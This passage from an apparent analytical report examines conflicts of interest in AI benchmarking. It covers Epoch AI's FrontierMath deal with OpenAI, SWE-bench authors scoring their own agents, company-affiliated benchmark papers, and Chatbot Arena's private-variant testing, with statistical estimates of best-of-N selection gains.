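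Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three projects with OpenAI: the original benchmark, a 2026 audit of its data, and a tool for a newer benchmark. Epoch also names Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as past or present clients, and says it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. It gives the size of nearly all the large donations it has received but not of its commercial contracts, so readers still can't tell how much OpenAI paid for FrontierMath or what share of Epoch's income that was.

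Sevilla conceded in June 2025 that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath scores. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equitable access, either by publishing the questions or selling access to any company that wanted it.

### Terms in later projects

Epoch applied different terms in July 2025, when xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and said it would publish the results regardless of how the model did. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, with network errors or timeouts on eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch published the result. Epoch thus used its right to publish when the client had little to gain, though one unflattering score doesn't prove that clients never influence its work.

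Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, came out in July 2026. It uses problems that mathematicians have not solved, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to see. For each problem, Epoch writes a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* says that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and sells access to these programs to any buyer. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Its rivals can now buy the same access, which they could not do with the original FrontierMath, but a university group developing its own model might not be able to afford it.

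Other recent projects disclose ties but not contract terms. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) states that three authors work for Microsoft, whose Phi-4 model they tested, and that a fourth has received money directly or indirectly from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is far more than FrontierMath's readers were told in November 2024. But the statement gives no amounts and doesn't make clear whether the money supported this benchmark.

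First Proof, in which mathematicians set research problems for AI, began with no funding and no formal grading, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. For the first batch, the organisers posted ten problems online and gave companies and the public a week to try them. No company had bought any rights over the test, but the organisers struggled to check some of the solutions and often couldn't tell how much a human had helped. For the second batch, they set up a nonprofit foundation and introduced stricter controls. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that they also required access and transparency from any company that wanted to take part.

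None of these later projects is a university benchmark commissioned by an AI company, so they show which terms are possible but not which terms universities usually accept. Public and charitable money could make such contracts less necessary. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) urge governments and philanthropists to pay for held-out tests run by organisations outside the leading AI companies, and they name Epoch among those already doing part of this work. Epoch received $70,000 from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, but OpenAI still owned the problems it had commissioned.

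## When benchmark authors also build or work for the systems being ranked

Author overlap means that a person or group is involved in both a benchmark and a system scored on it. A company whose employee helps write a benchmark can learn its questions without the kind of contract OpenAI needed to read FrontierMath's. The overlap is strongest when a team ranks a system it built. Weaker forms, in roughly descending order, are a co-author who works for a submitter, a team member who owns shares in a submitter or consults for one, a student with an internship or job offer at one, and a submitter's recent employee who has since joined the team. The order is rough because a professor with a large shareholding may have more at stake than a junior engineer on a salary.

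### Teams that rank their own systems

A team that enters its own system in its benchmark can choose tasks the system handles well, design the system around test items the team already knows, or change the scoring rule after seeing where the system fails. The team also decides how much effort to put into rival systems. Dated records of the tasks, code and scoring rule would help show whether any of this happened, as would testing the same system on another team's benchmark.

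The coding benchmark SWE-bench and the scaffold SWE-agent come from nearly the same group at Princeton. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 public Python projects. A model gets a report or request along with the project's code, and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. In March 2024, six of the seven SWE-bench authors and one new colleague announced SWE-agent, which gives a language model simple commands for searching and editing code. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) reported in *SWE-agent* that the system solved 12.47% of SWE-bench tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with a previous best of 3.8%.

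The team probably did not choose the tasks to suit SWE-agent. It started with about 90,000 code changes and kept those that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. A script can apply these rules without anyone judging individual tasks. The team also published the benchmark five months before it announced SWE-agent.

The news list on the SWE-bench site also dates SWE-bench Lite, a cheaper subset of 300 tasks, to March 2024, so the team picked the subset when it had an agent of its own. If the choice had favoured SWE-agent, its score should have risen more on Lite than the scores of other methods. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent went from 12.5% on the full benchmark to 18.0% on Lite, while a simple method that only retrieves relevant files roughly doubled its score, from 1.3% to 2.7%. These results show no clear sign of favouritism, but the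 evidence is weak because 2.7% is only eight tasks and SWE-agent gained more in percentage points.

The team also knew the test items, as did anyone else who had downloaded them. Yang and colleagues report that they chose SWE-agent's design using a separate development set. They then compared it with eight variants on the Lite test tasks, and the published design beat them all. This could happen because the design was good or because the team had chosen it using those same tasks. A dated record of every configuration would let an outsider distinguish between these explanations.

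Picking a lucky configuration would have raised the main result only slightly. With 2,294 tasks, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the best of ten equally good designs would score about one point too high. Building SWE-agent around particular test problems could have raised the score more. However, SWE-agent also fixed 87.7% of the Python problems in HumanEvalFix, which other researchers had built, so its success wasn't confined to the team's own benchmark.

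The comparison with a simpler agent is more open to criticism. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent solved 10.7 percentage points more of the Lite tasks than an agent with only standard Linux commands. But in that comparison, only SWE-agent had a worked demonstration in its prompt. With a demonstration, the simpler agent scored 11.0%, which cuts the gap to seven points. Yang and colleagues published both scores and used the fairer one in their results section, but a team that compares its own work with an alternative has a reason to present the larger gap first.

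A team's own model can lose on the benchmark the team wrote. In the original SWE-bench paper, Jimenez and colleagues also tested their own model, SWE-Llama. They trained it on 19,000 examples from 37 other projects to keep the test projects out of its training data. The larger version solved 0.70% of the tasks, while Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.97%.

Both papers disclose a National Science Foundation grant and an award from Oracle. The SWE-agent paper cites the benchmark as the work of Jimenez and others, as it would any outside paper, and readers have to compare the author lists to see the full overlap.

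The SWE-bench team has since made better use of its agents by testing other people's models with them. Its Bash Only leaderboard runs every model with mini-SWE-agent, the team's minimal scaffold, so the ranking still depends partly on the team's own software. The maintainers say they make only general fixes to this scaffold and do not tune it for higher scores. It may still suit some models better than others, and running the models with a second scaffold would show whether it does. OpenAI funded SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset used for this leaderboard, but Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus came first with 76.8% in results reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison.

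A team that competes on its own leaderboard has an interest in who else may enter. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, the Verified and Multilingual leaderboards have accepted entries only from academic teams and research institutions since 18 November 2025, and they require open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications. These rules make entries easier to reproduce but also keep out company agents that might beat the team's own.

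### Co-authors who work for a submitter

A benchmark author who works for a ranked company can influence tasks and scoring, and can pass questions or early results to colleagues who train the company's model. Critics of a benchmark can have the same conflict of interest. Cohere employees, for example, audited a leaderboard on which their company competes. One check is to record who wrote each task, then compare the company's score on its employees' tasks with its score on the rest. Epoch similarly compared results on FrontierMath problems that OpenAI had seen with results on those it hadn't.

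*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) tests whether models can rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation, without the source code. Eleven of the twelve authors list Meta as an affiliation, and two of those also list Stanford or Harvard. The twelfth lists only Stanford. The team tested nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, which had released a competing model, Muse Spark, a month earlier. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Muse Spark was competitive with the other three companies' leading models across many tasks in Meta's own tests.

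ProgramBench leaves out Muse Spark, so Meta's researchers avoided grading their employer's model. They still graded its rivals, none of which fully solved any of the 200 tasks. If Meta later advertises a ProgramBench score, readers should know that its own researchers built the test.

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests, and the team discarded any that the original program failed. Claude models took the top three places. Because the tests check how the original program behaves, the agent could not make up expected answers that favored Claude models, but it may have tested features that other Claude models also tend to notice. A second set of tests written by another company's model would show whether this affected the ranking.

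Using each vendor's default settings protected the authors from the charge that they had picked settings to hurt a rival. But the defaults led to very different amounts of work. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 requests and $0.33 per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93 requests and $3.81. Within a week of the paper's release, co-author Lieret (2026) reported that the newer GPT-5.5 had fully solved a task, and that it had beaten Opus 4.7 on every measure when both models ran at a very high effort setting. Because both the model and the setting had changed, this doesn't show how much the defaults had lowered GPT-5.4's scores.

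*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a company's benchmark for the kind of product it sells. It tests customer-service agents that must guide a simulated user through problems such as a phone with no mobile data. Three of the five authors list only Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, as their affiliation. A fourth lists only the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a research institute, and the fifth lists all three organizations. The authors ranked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but no Sierra product.

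Sierra therefore didn't grade itself, but its staff helped decide what good customer service looks like, which could help the company if customers later judge its product by the same standard. The authors limited their discretion by having a program combine small faults into 2,285 telecoms tasks, from which they drew a balanced sample of 114. They also checked the simulated user by hand and reported mistakes in 16% of telecoms conversations.

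Both papers disclose employment through the affiliations on the first page, and their acknowledgements thank individuals without mentioning shares or consulting. Affiliations also go out of date. John Yang and Ofir Press, who worked on SWE-bench and SWE-agent at Princeton, list Meta on *ProgramBench*, and their former colleague Karthik Narasimhan lists Sierra on *τ²-Bench*. A paper records an author's employer once, but a leaderboard may add models for years, so it needs a current list of its maintainers' employers. The *Contributors* page for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, acknowledges grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. It doesn't give employers for most contributors, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them work for the companies being ranked.

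### Shares, job offers and former employers

A professor who owns shares in a submitter or consults for it can influence the same choices as an employee. The author list doesn't show this tie, because the professor's affiliation is still the university. Only a declaration would reveal it, and the declaration should give the approximate size of the holding or fee. To find out whether the tie affected the scores, someone with no such tie would have to repeat the evaluation and review the choice of tasks.

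In university groups, students' career plans may matter more than professors' investments. Students often write the scoring script and read the transcripts, so they have more control over the scores than their junior position suggests. A student who wants a job at a company might accept doubtful answers from its model, describe its failures gently, or show the questions to friends from an internship there. Supervisors also benefit when their students get good jobs, because it helps them recruit new students.

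The pressure on a student to favor a company may be greatest while the company is deciding whether to offer them a job. A policy that covers only accepted jobs would miss this period. The same problem can arise outside universities, as with the job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic. Comparing the date of the application with the dates of changes to the scoring script would show whether the student had an opportunity to help the company. To check for actual bias, a colleague could re-mark a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

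In *τ²-Bench*, a footnote beside Honghua Dong's name reads "Work done during internship", and readers can identify the company from the affiliations. The footnote doesn't include the dates or whether a job offer followed, but few papers would. An internship at a company whose model the student is scoring would need more explanation than one at the company building the benchmark, because the student could change that model's rank.

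Someone who has recently left an AI company for a university benchmark team may still own shares in the company or have close friends there. They may also know which prompts work best with the company's models, and could give those models an advantage without meaning to. A grudge could have the opposite effect. The team can record when the person left and what shares they still own, and have someone else choose the settings for that company's models. If those models do unusually well or badly with the team's prompts compared with other people's, the team should recheck its prompts.

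### How many papers have company authors

*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) searched more than 10,000 machine-learning conference papers and found three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Yet roughly 15% to 20% of papers with only academic authors mentioned a company in their acknowledgements, a tie that a count of author affiliations would miss.

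Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted author affiliations on papers in natural-language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They started from a definition of conflict of interest close to the one in medicine, but used a simpler rule for counting, which treats a paper as having a conflict if any author lists a for-profit company as an affiliation.

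In a sample of 58,687 papers from the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main association, 16,226 (27.65%) had at least one company author. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. The share was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, and 18% at workshops.

The paper acknowledges that its measure is "literal and strict". It counts every company author regardless of subject, so a paper on Latin grammar with a co-author from a bank would be included. It also counts 1,574 papers written only by company employees, who had no university's interests to balance against their company's. Without those, 14,652 papers remain, or 25.0% of the sample. Even then, a professor may have no tie to the company beyond co-authoring a paper with its employee.

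The measure also misses conflicts that come from shares, consulting fees, grants, computing credits and job offers. Bosten and Kleinberg didn't examine benchmark papers separately or test whether company authors reported different results. Their figures are a good count of papers with company authors, but they don't show how often a company tie threatened anyone's judgement.

Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the ACL did not require a conflict-of-interest statement from authors, although academic journals required one from the same people. They suggest adding a checkbox or short statement to the submission form. This would take almost no effort and would reveal some of the ties that don't show up in affiliations.

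### The case for letting builders write tests

Banning people from ranking systems they build or work on would exclude many of those best able to write a good benchmark. People who build a system see how it fails, which outsiders may miss if they see only its final score. The Princeton team found that 51.7% of SWE-agent's runs with GPT-4 Turbo included at least one failed attempt to edit a file. A benchmark author who knows this can distinguish between a model that misunderstood a bug and one that understood it but couldn't use the editor.

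A new benchmark also needs a system that can make some progress on it. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench more than ninefold over simple file retrieval, so the low early scores reflected poor tools as well as a weak model. Other groups could then start from working code. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), by an outside team, used the agent supplied with Terminal-Bench, unmodified, as "a fair and reproducible starting point". A shared agent also makes models easier to compare.

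Authors who use their own benchmark have a reason to repair it, and companies can supply engineers to help. The acknowledgements in *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, credit an NVIDIA employee with fixing how the software handles timeouts.

These are good reasons to involve builders, but none requires builders to have sole control of the ranking. The easiest safeguard is to label a team's own entries and list its members' employers. *ShellBench* sets a good example by naming several outside helpers, their employers and what each person did, and by disclosing that Amazon Web Services paid for the computing. But a label can't correct a biased score, and people who see only the ranking in an advertisement may never see the label.

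Separating roles gives more protection: one group writes the tasks and scoring rule while another builds the system and sees only development examples. A small team may not have enough people for this, but it can publish the tasks and scoring rule before it starts on the system. This prevents the team from tailoring the tasks to its system, but the team could still tune the system to the published tasks, so it would also need new tasks that nobody had seen before the system was final.

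Outsiders can also do the scoring. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results from Epoch's own runs on 484 of the 500 tasks. Epoch explains that the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. For ShellBench, Google's Kaggle team ran the tasks intended for public release. That gives readers a check on the ShellBench team, but Google would be a poor choice as the only outside scorer of a ranking that included its own models.

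An independent scorer who reruns a benchmark under its original instructions will repeat any flaw in the scoring rule, not reveal it. METR (2026) tested SWE-bench Verified's scoring rule by having project maintainers review code changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic grader. It found that many of the changes would not have been good enough to merge into the projects.

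## Equal treatment of submitters: Chatbot Arena from university project to company

Visitors to Chatbot Arena's website write the questions and pick the winners, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to read or fixed set of questions for an author to tailor to a favourite model. But the people who run the site decide which models appear, how often, how many versions a company may try and which scores become public. If they decide these things differently for different submitters, they can change the ranking without altering any votes.

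### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, declaring a tie or rejecting both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the pair and reveals the names only after the vote, so nobody can vote for a brand. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also describes a filter that discards conversations naming a model or its developer.

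Counting wins alone would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The site first used Elo ratings, which come from chess and change after every game. In December 2023 LMSYS, the research organisation then running the site, switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that this made the ratings much more stable. Bradley-Terry assumes that a competitor m with strength ξₘ beats a rival k with probability 1 / (1 + e^(ξₖ − ξₘ)), and the strengths are chosen to best fit the votes. Two models that have never met can be compared if a chain of shared opponents connects them.

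The published scores use the same scale as chess ratings. A 100-point lead means about a 64% chance of winning a vote, and a 17-point lead means about 52%. Each score has a confidence interval. Under the paper's method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

*Chatbot Arena* also compared visitors' votes with the judgements of Berkeley graduate students who had fact-checked the answers. Visitors agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The votes are therefore a decent guide to which answer people prefer, although visitors missed some factual errors.

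### When the team's own model came first

The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the first leaderboard that May, based on about 4,700 votes collected over a week. The group's own Vicuna-13B ranked first of nine models, and another of its models ranked sixth. The group had built Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA model further on conversations that users had shared. Ion Stoica, a co-author, had also co-founded Databricks, whose model ranked seventh.

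The leaderboard named each model's developer, so readers could see that the team was ranking its own work. Blind voting also gave the team little opportunity to help Vicuna once a vote had begun. The choice of opponents mattered more, because the first leaderboard's nine models were all open, and Vicuna fell to fourth a week later when LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) added GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5. The team doesn't seem to have kept stronger models out to win, since its first announcement said that all three were already available for voting.

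### From donated computing to paying customers

At first the project relied on gifts. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi donated computing for the first leaderboard. By 2024 the acknowledgements in *Chatbot Arena* listed 16 supporters, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Google and Microsoft. Google's Gemini was one of the ranked models. The acknowledgements don't list amounts or what each supporter provided.

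The project became a company called LMArena in April 2025 and later shortened its name to Arena. Its announcement said that it hadn't fully worked out a business model, but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to speed up their development. It also promised that the leaderboard would never favour any provider. A month later LMArena announced $100 million in initial funding, led by a16z and UC Investments, which is the University of California's asset management arm according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The university system where the project began therefore has a financial interest in the company's success, as well as an academic interest in sound measurement.

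In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, offering detailed analyses of its users' votes, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports annualised revenue of $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year, but Arena's customers pay for what they use and could quickly spend less. In October 2026 the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

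### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

The most detailed outside study of the site, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025, before the company had a paid service. It combined records of two million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which had submitted several models to the leaderboard. The others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, which also develops models. The paper acknowledges these submissions by Cohere and says the study grew out of them, after the authors noticed that one Cohere model was appearing less often than commercial rivals.

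Singh and colleagues looked for private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that a company tests under an anonymous name. They sampled battles on the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which company was behind each unfamiliar name. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10. Including the separate leaderboard for image understanding, Meta had 43. They found none from academic laboratories. The site didn't require companies to publish the variants' scores, so a company could test many and release only the best.

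Some companies' models also appeared far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller developer, exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%.

Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise, but it also gives the developer more information about what voters ask. A company that runs its model through its own API sees every prompt the site sends it. A developer whose model runs on somebody else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model from the site. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January 2025.

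To estimate how useful the data could be, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. With no Arena data, the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of the prompts in ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site. With 70% Arena data, it won on 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, didn't improve, so the Arena data seems to have made it better at answering Arena's kind of question without making it more capable overall.

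The site also retired models somewhat unevenly. It had officially retired 47 models, but the study found that it had reduced 205 of the 243 models to almost no appearances without telling their developers. The site had dropped about 80% of proprietary models, compared with 88% of those with public weights and 89% of fully open-source ones.

Retiring a model can distort a ranking when visitors' questions change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A multilingual model retired early would have missed many of the questions it handled best. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths depended on the task, and found that removing one halfway through changed the final ranking. They used hypothetical win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how much it affected the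 real leaderboard.

### How much a company gains by choosing its best score

Suppose a company tests N equally good variants, each with a true score of μ. Each measured score differs from μ by a random error, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, variant i scores μ + sZᵢ, where Zᵢ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The highest score is μ + s × max(Z₁, …, Z_N). On average it is too high by s × E_N, where E_N is the expected maximum of N such draws.

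A company that tests one model and publishes the result gains nothing on average, because E₁ is zero. The gain rises quickly over the first few variants and more slowly after that. E_N is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

The published error bars give an estimate of s. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site's organisers. The copies scored 1052 (+21/−22) and 1069 (+19/−23). If these are 95% intervals, as is usual, s is about 21 / 1.96, or 11 points.

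Calculating from the number of votes gives a similar result. If a model faces evenly matched opponents whose scores are well measured, its own score after n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and just over 6 for 3,000. The formula ignores ties, which make votes slightly less noisy.

| Equal variants tested | Expected best, in standard errors | Average gain with 1,000 votes each | Average gain with 3,000 votes each |
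|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A gain of 22 points would raise a model's chance of winning a vote against an equal opponent by only about three percentage points. It could still change the model's rank, because scores are close together. The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B were only 17 points apart, and four other models ranked between them.

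Error bars don't account for this kind of selection. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, the chance that at least one scores more than 1.96 standard errors too high is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. If the company then publishes its best result, the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the model's true score about half the time, compared with 2.5% of the time for a single test.

In practice, variants differ in quality, so a company that picks the highest score is partly picking a better model. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of t and the measurement error has a standard deviation of s, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). The winner's measured score exceeds the family's true average by E_N × √(t² + s²) on average, where E_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. A fraction t² / (t² + s²) of that lead is real, and the rest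 is luck. With 27 variants and both t and s equal to 11, the average lead is about 31 points, half of which is luck.

Singh and colleagues saw a larger gap when they submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so the versions probably did differ in quality. However, Singh and colleagues describe these as the highest and lowest scores they obtained, so the gap may exaggerate the difference.

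### Which of Arena's objections hold up

Arena replied that the study contained several factual errors, and it was right to criticise the simulation behind the largest figures. Singh and colleagues drew the variants' scores from a distribution centred on 1200, and the size of the gain depended on the spread they chose. The paper's May 2025 text also gives two inconsistent results. In one place, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50. By the formula above, the first would need a spread of about 65 points and the second about 27, so neither gain is good evidence of what happened on the site.

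Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table shows 14 points for the same case, and ties could account for the difference, so Arena's estimate is reasonable. But it depends on a generous number of votes. With 1,000 votes per variant, the gain from 50 tests would be about 1.7 times as large.

Arena also objected that the two identical models had overlapping confidence intervals. They did overlap, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. Two identical models would differ by at least that much roughly a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show a fault in how the site calculates scores. However, a company that can test many variants benefits from this noise, so the objection doesn't answer the complaint about choosing the best score.

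The company next argued that any bias disappears as people cast fresh votes. Fresh votes do wear away the part of a boost that comes from luck, but not the real advantage of having more models to choose between. If the site pools old and new votes, a 22-point boost from 1,000 early votes falls to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh ones, and to about 2 after 9,000. By then, the developer may already have advertised its launch-day rank. The correction also works only if the released model is the one visitors tested. Singh and colleagues warned that the site didn't guarantee this, citing press coverage of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

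Arena argues that the remaining advantage is a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. This is a reasonable defence of private testing but a less convincing one of private scores, since a company would learn just as much if the site later published every variant's results. The variant that Arena's voters like best also may not be the best for other users.

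The two sides also disagreed about whether every company had the same opportunity to test models privately. Arena said that any provider could test as many variants as Arena's systems could handle, and that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine models, including vision models, since January 2025, which it said was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the suggestion that the site reserved private testing for the largest companies. But Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants. Smaller developers may not have realised this earlier, and a university group with one finished model would have gained little from the permission.

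Arena largely accepted the facts about how unequally models appeared. It said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is a legitimate reason for a free website that needs visitors, but the practice still gives the leading developers more data they can use to stay ahead.

Two smaller disputes are easier to settle. Arena said the study undercounted open models, giving their share as 8.8% when it was 40.9%. The study's May 2025 text gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models with public weights, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena was right that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so a 112% improvement there doesn't mean a 112% improvement with human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings closely match the human ones. Their experiment supports the claim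 that the data help a model on Arena's kind of question, but it can't show how many places a developer would gain.

### What the April 2026 policy allows

Under Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, developers may still test several private variants at once, limited only by the capacity of Arena's systems. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, gives the developer the results privately and removes the variant from the site. The developer can also withdraw a variant early. Arena shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models.

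Once Arena starts testing a public model, it also won't pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end, so a company can't hide a bad result. If the developer tested the model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. This rule is broader than Arena's first promise in 2025, which applied only when a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. It is also vaguer, because the first promise required 2,000 fresh votes and the current policy gives no number.

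The rules on early releases address the worry about swapped models. A developer that wants a score shortly before launch must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and release the model within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. The developer may still choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the visitor's question. That leaves some room to adapt the model's answers to Arena's voters without changing the model itself.

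Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores, a public limit on private variants (they suggested three at a time), equal rates of retirement, fairer sampling and a full list of retired models. Arena now publishes the list of retired models but hasn't adopted the ban or the limit. It still reserves the right to retire a model, for example when other providers offer cheaper and better ones.

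Under Arena's policy, public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments for new and leading models, and every battle must include at least one public model. Arena says that reweighting the votes keeps its scores unbiased, whatever chances it sets. For instance, if one pair appears twice as often as another, each vote on the more frequent pair counts half as much. Reweighting corrects for unequal sampling, but it can't remove the luck in a score that a developer selected from many, and it doesn't affect how much data each developer collects.

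Outsiders may now find the ranking harder to check. In its superseded *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. The 2026 policy promises only "a fraction of the data". In January 2026, LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reported 50 million votes and 145,000 published battles, which is about 0.3% of the number of votes. A random sample of that size can still reveal a large error in the main ranking. But Arena chooses what to release, and a sample from public models can't show how many private variants a company tried.

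### Can a ranking stay neutral when ranked companies pay?

Arena has good commercial reasons to be fair. Developers advertise their rank because the public trusts it, and proof that Arena had sold a place would damage both the leaderboard and the paid service. Large developers also compete with one another, so each has reason to watch for favours to the others. When LMArena launched the paid service, it promised to use the same method for every model regardless of commercial interest, and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open models.

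Nobody has shown that a payment changed a score. The inequalities that Singh and colleagues documented arose before the paid service existed, so it can't have caused them. At the time, the site was a university project or had only just become a company. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large providers.

The paid service gives Arena a new reason to keep some of those arrangements. Its investor Felicis says that the world's leading model developers use the service, and the research firm Sacra notes that Arena's growth depends on how actively AI laboratories test and release models. A strict limit on private variants could therefore cost the company money if those tests are part of what it sells, which the policy doesn't specify. Developers also want detailed data about voters, which can help them tailor their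 models to the leaderboard.

Competition between Arena's customers does little to ensure equal treatment. OpenAI and Google may each object if Arena favours the other, but both could benefit from rules that suit companies with dozens of variants to test. Such rules would disadvantage developers with fewer models and less money, including universities. Unlike the members of a benchmark consortium, Arena's submitters have no formal vote on its rules, so a small developer can complain about a change but can't block it.

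Arena's neutrality therefore seems more at risk from its rules than from vote tampering. Tampering would be fraud, and an employee or an outside analyst might expose it. A decision to show leading models more often, or to leave private testing unlimited, can be made openly and in good faith and benefit visitors, while also benefiting Arena's biggest customers. Arena's newer products may involve more such decisions. For example, somebody has to decide what counts as a departure from human values for the Alignment Index, which Arena released in October 2026 to measure how AI departs from those values.

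Arena could make the conflict easier to judge by publishing the share of its revenue that comes from companies on the leaderboard. Beside each new score, it could also list how many private variants the developer had tested and how many votes each received. Readers could then estimate how much choosing the best variant had raised the score, without Arena having to reveal the names or scores of the unreleased variants.

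## Whether funding ties change results, and whether readers discount them

Nobody has shown that a payment changed a score on Arena, or that OpenAI's money led Epoch to favour OpenAI's models on FrontierMath. A single case can rarely settle such a question, because nobody knows what the same team would have reported without the money. Medicine has enough clinical trials for researchers to compare company-funded trials with the rest. Medical researchers have also run experiments to test whether readers believe a result less once they know who paid for it.

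### Trustworthiness and trust

A funding tie can make a benchmark score less sound without reducing readers' trust in it, or reduce their trust in a score that is still sound.

Whether readers discount a score can depend on whether they know about the funding, rather than on whether the funding changed the result. Suppose a company secretly pays a benchmark team, and the company's model answers 180 of the 300 questions correctly, a score of 60%. The team then removes 40 questions as ambiguous, 30 of which the model had got wrong. The score rises to 170 out of 260, or about 65%, and readers believe it because they don't know about the payment. If the team had instead disclosed the payment and kept all 300 questions, the 60% score would be sound, but some readers would dismiss it.

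### The funding effect in medicine

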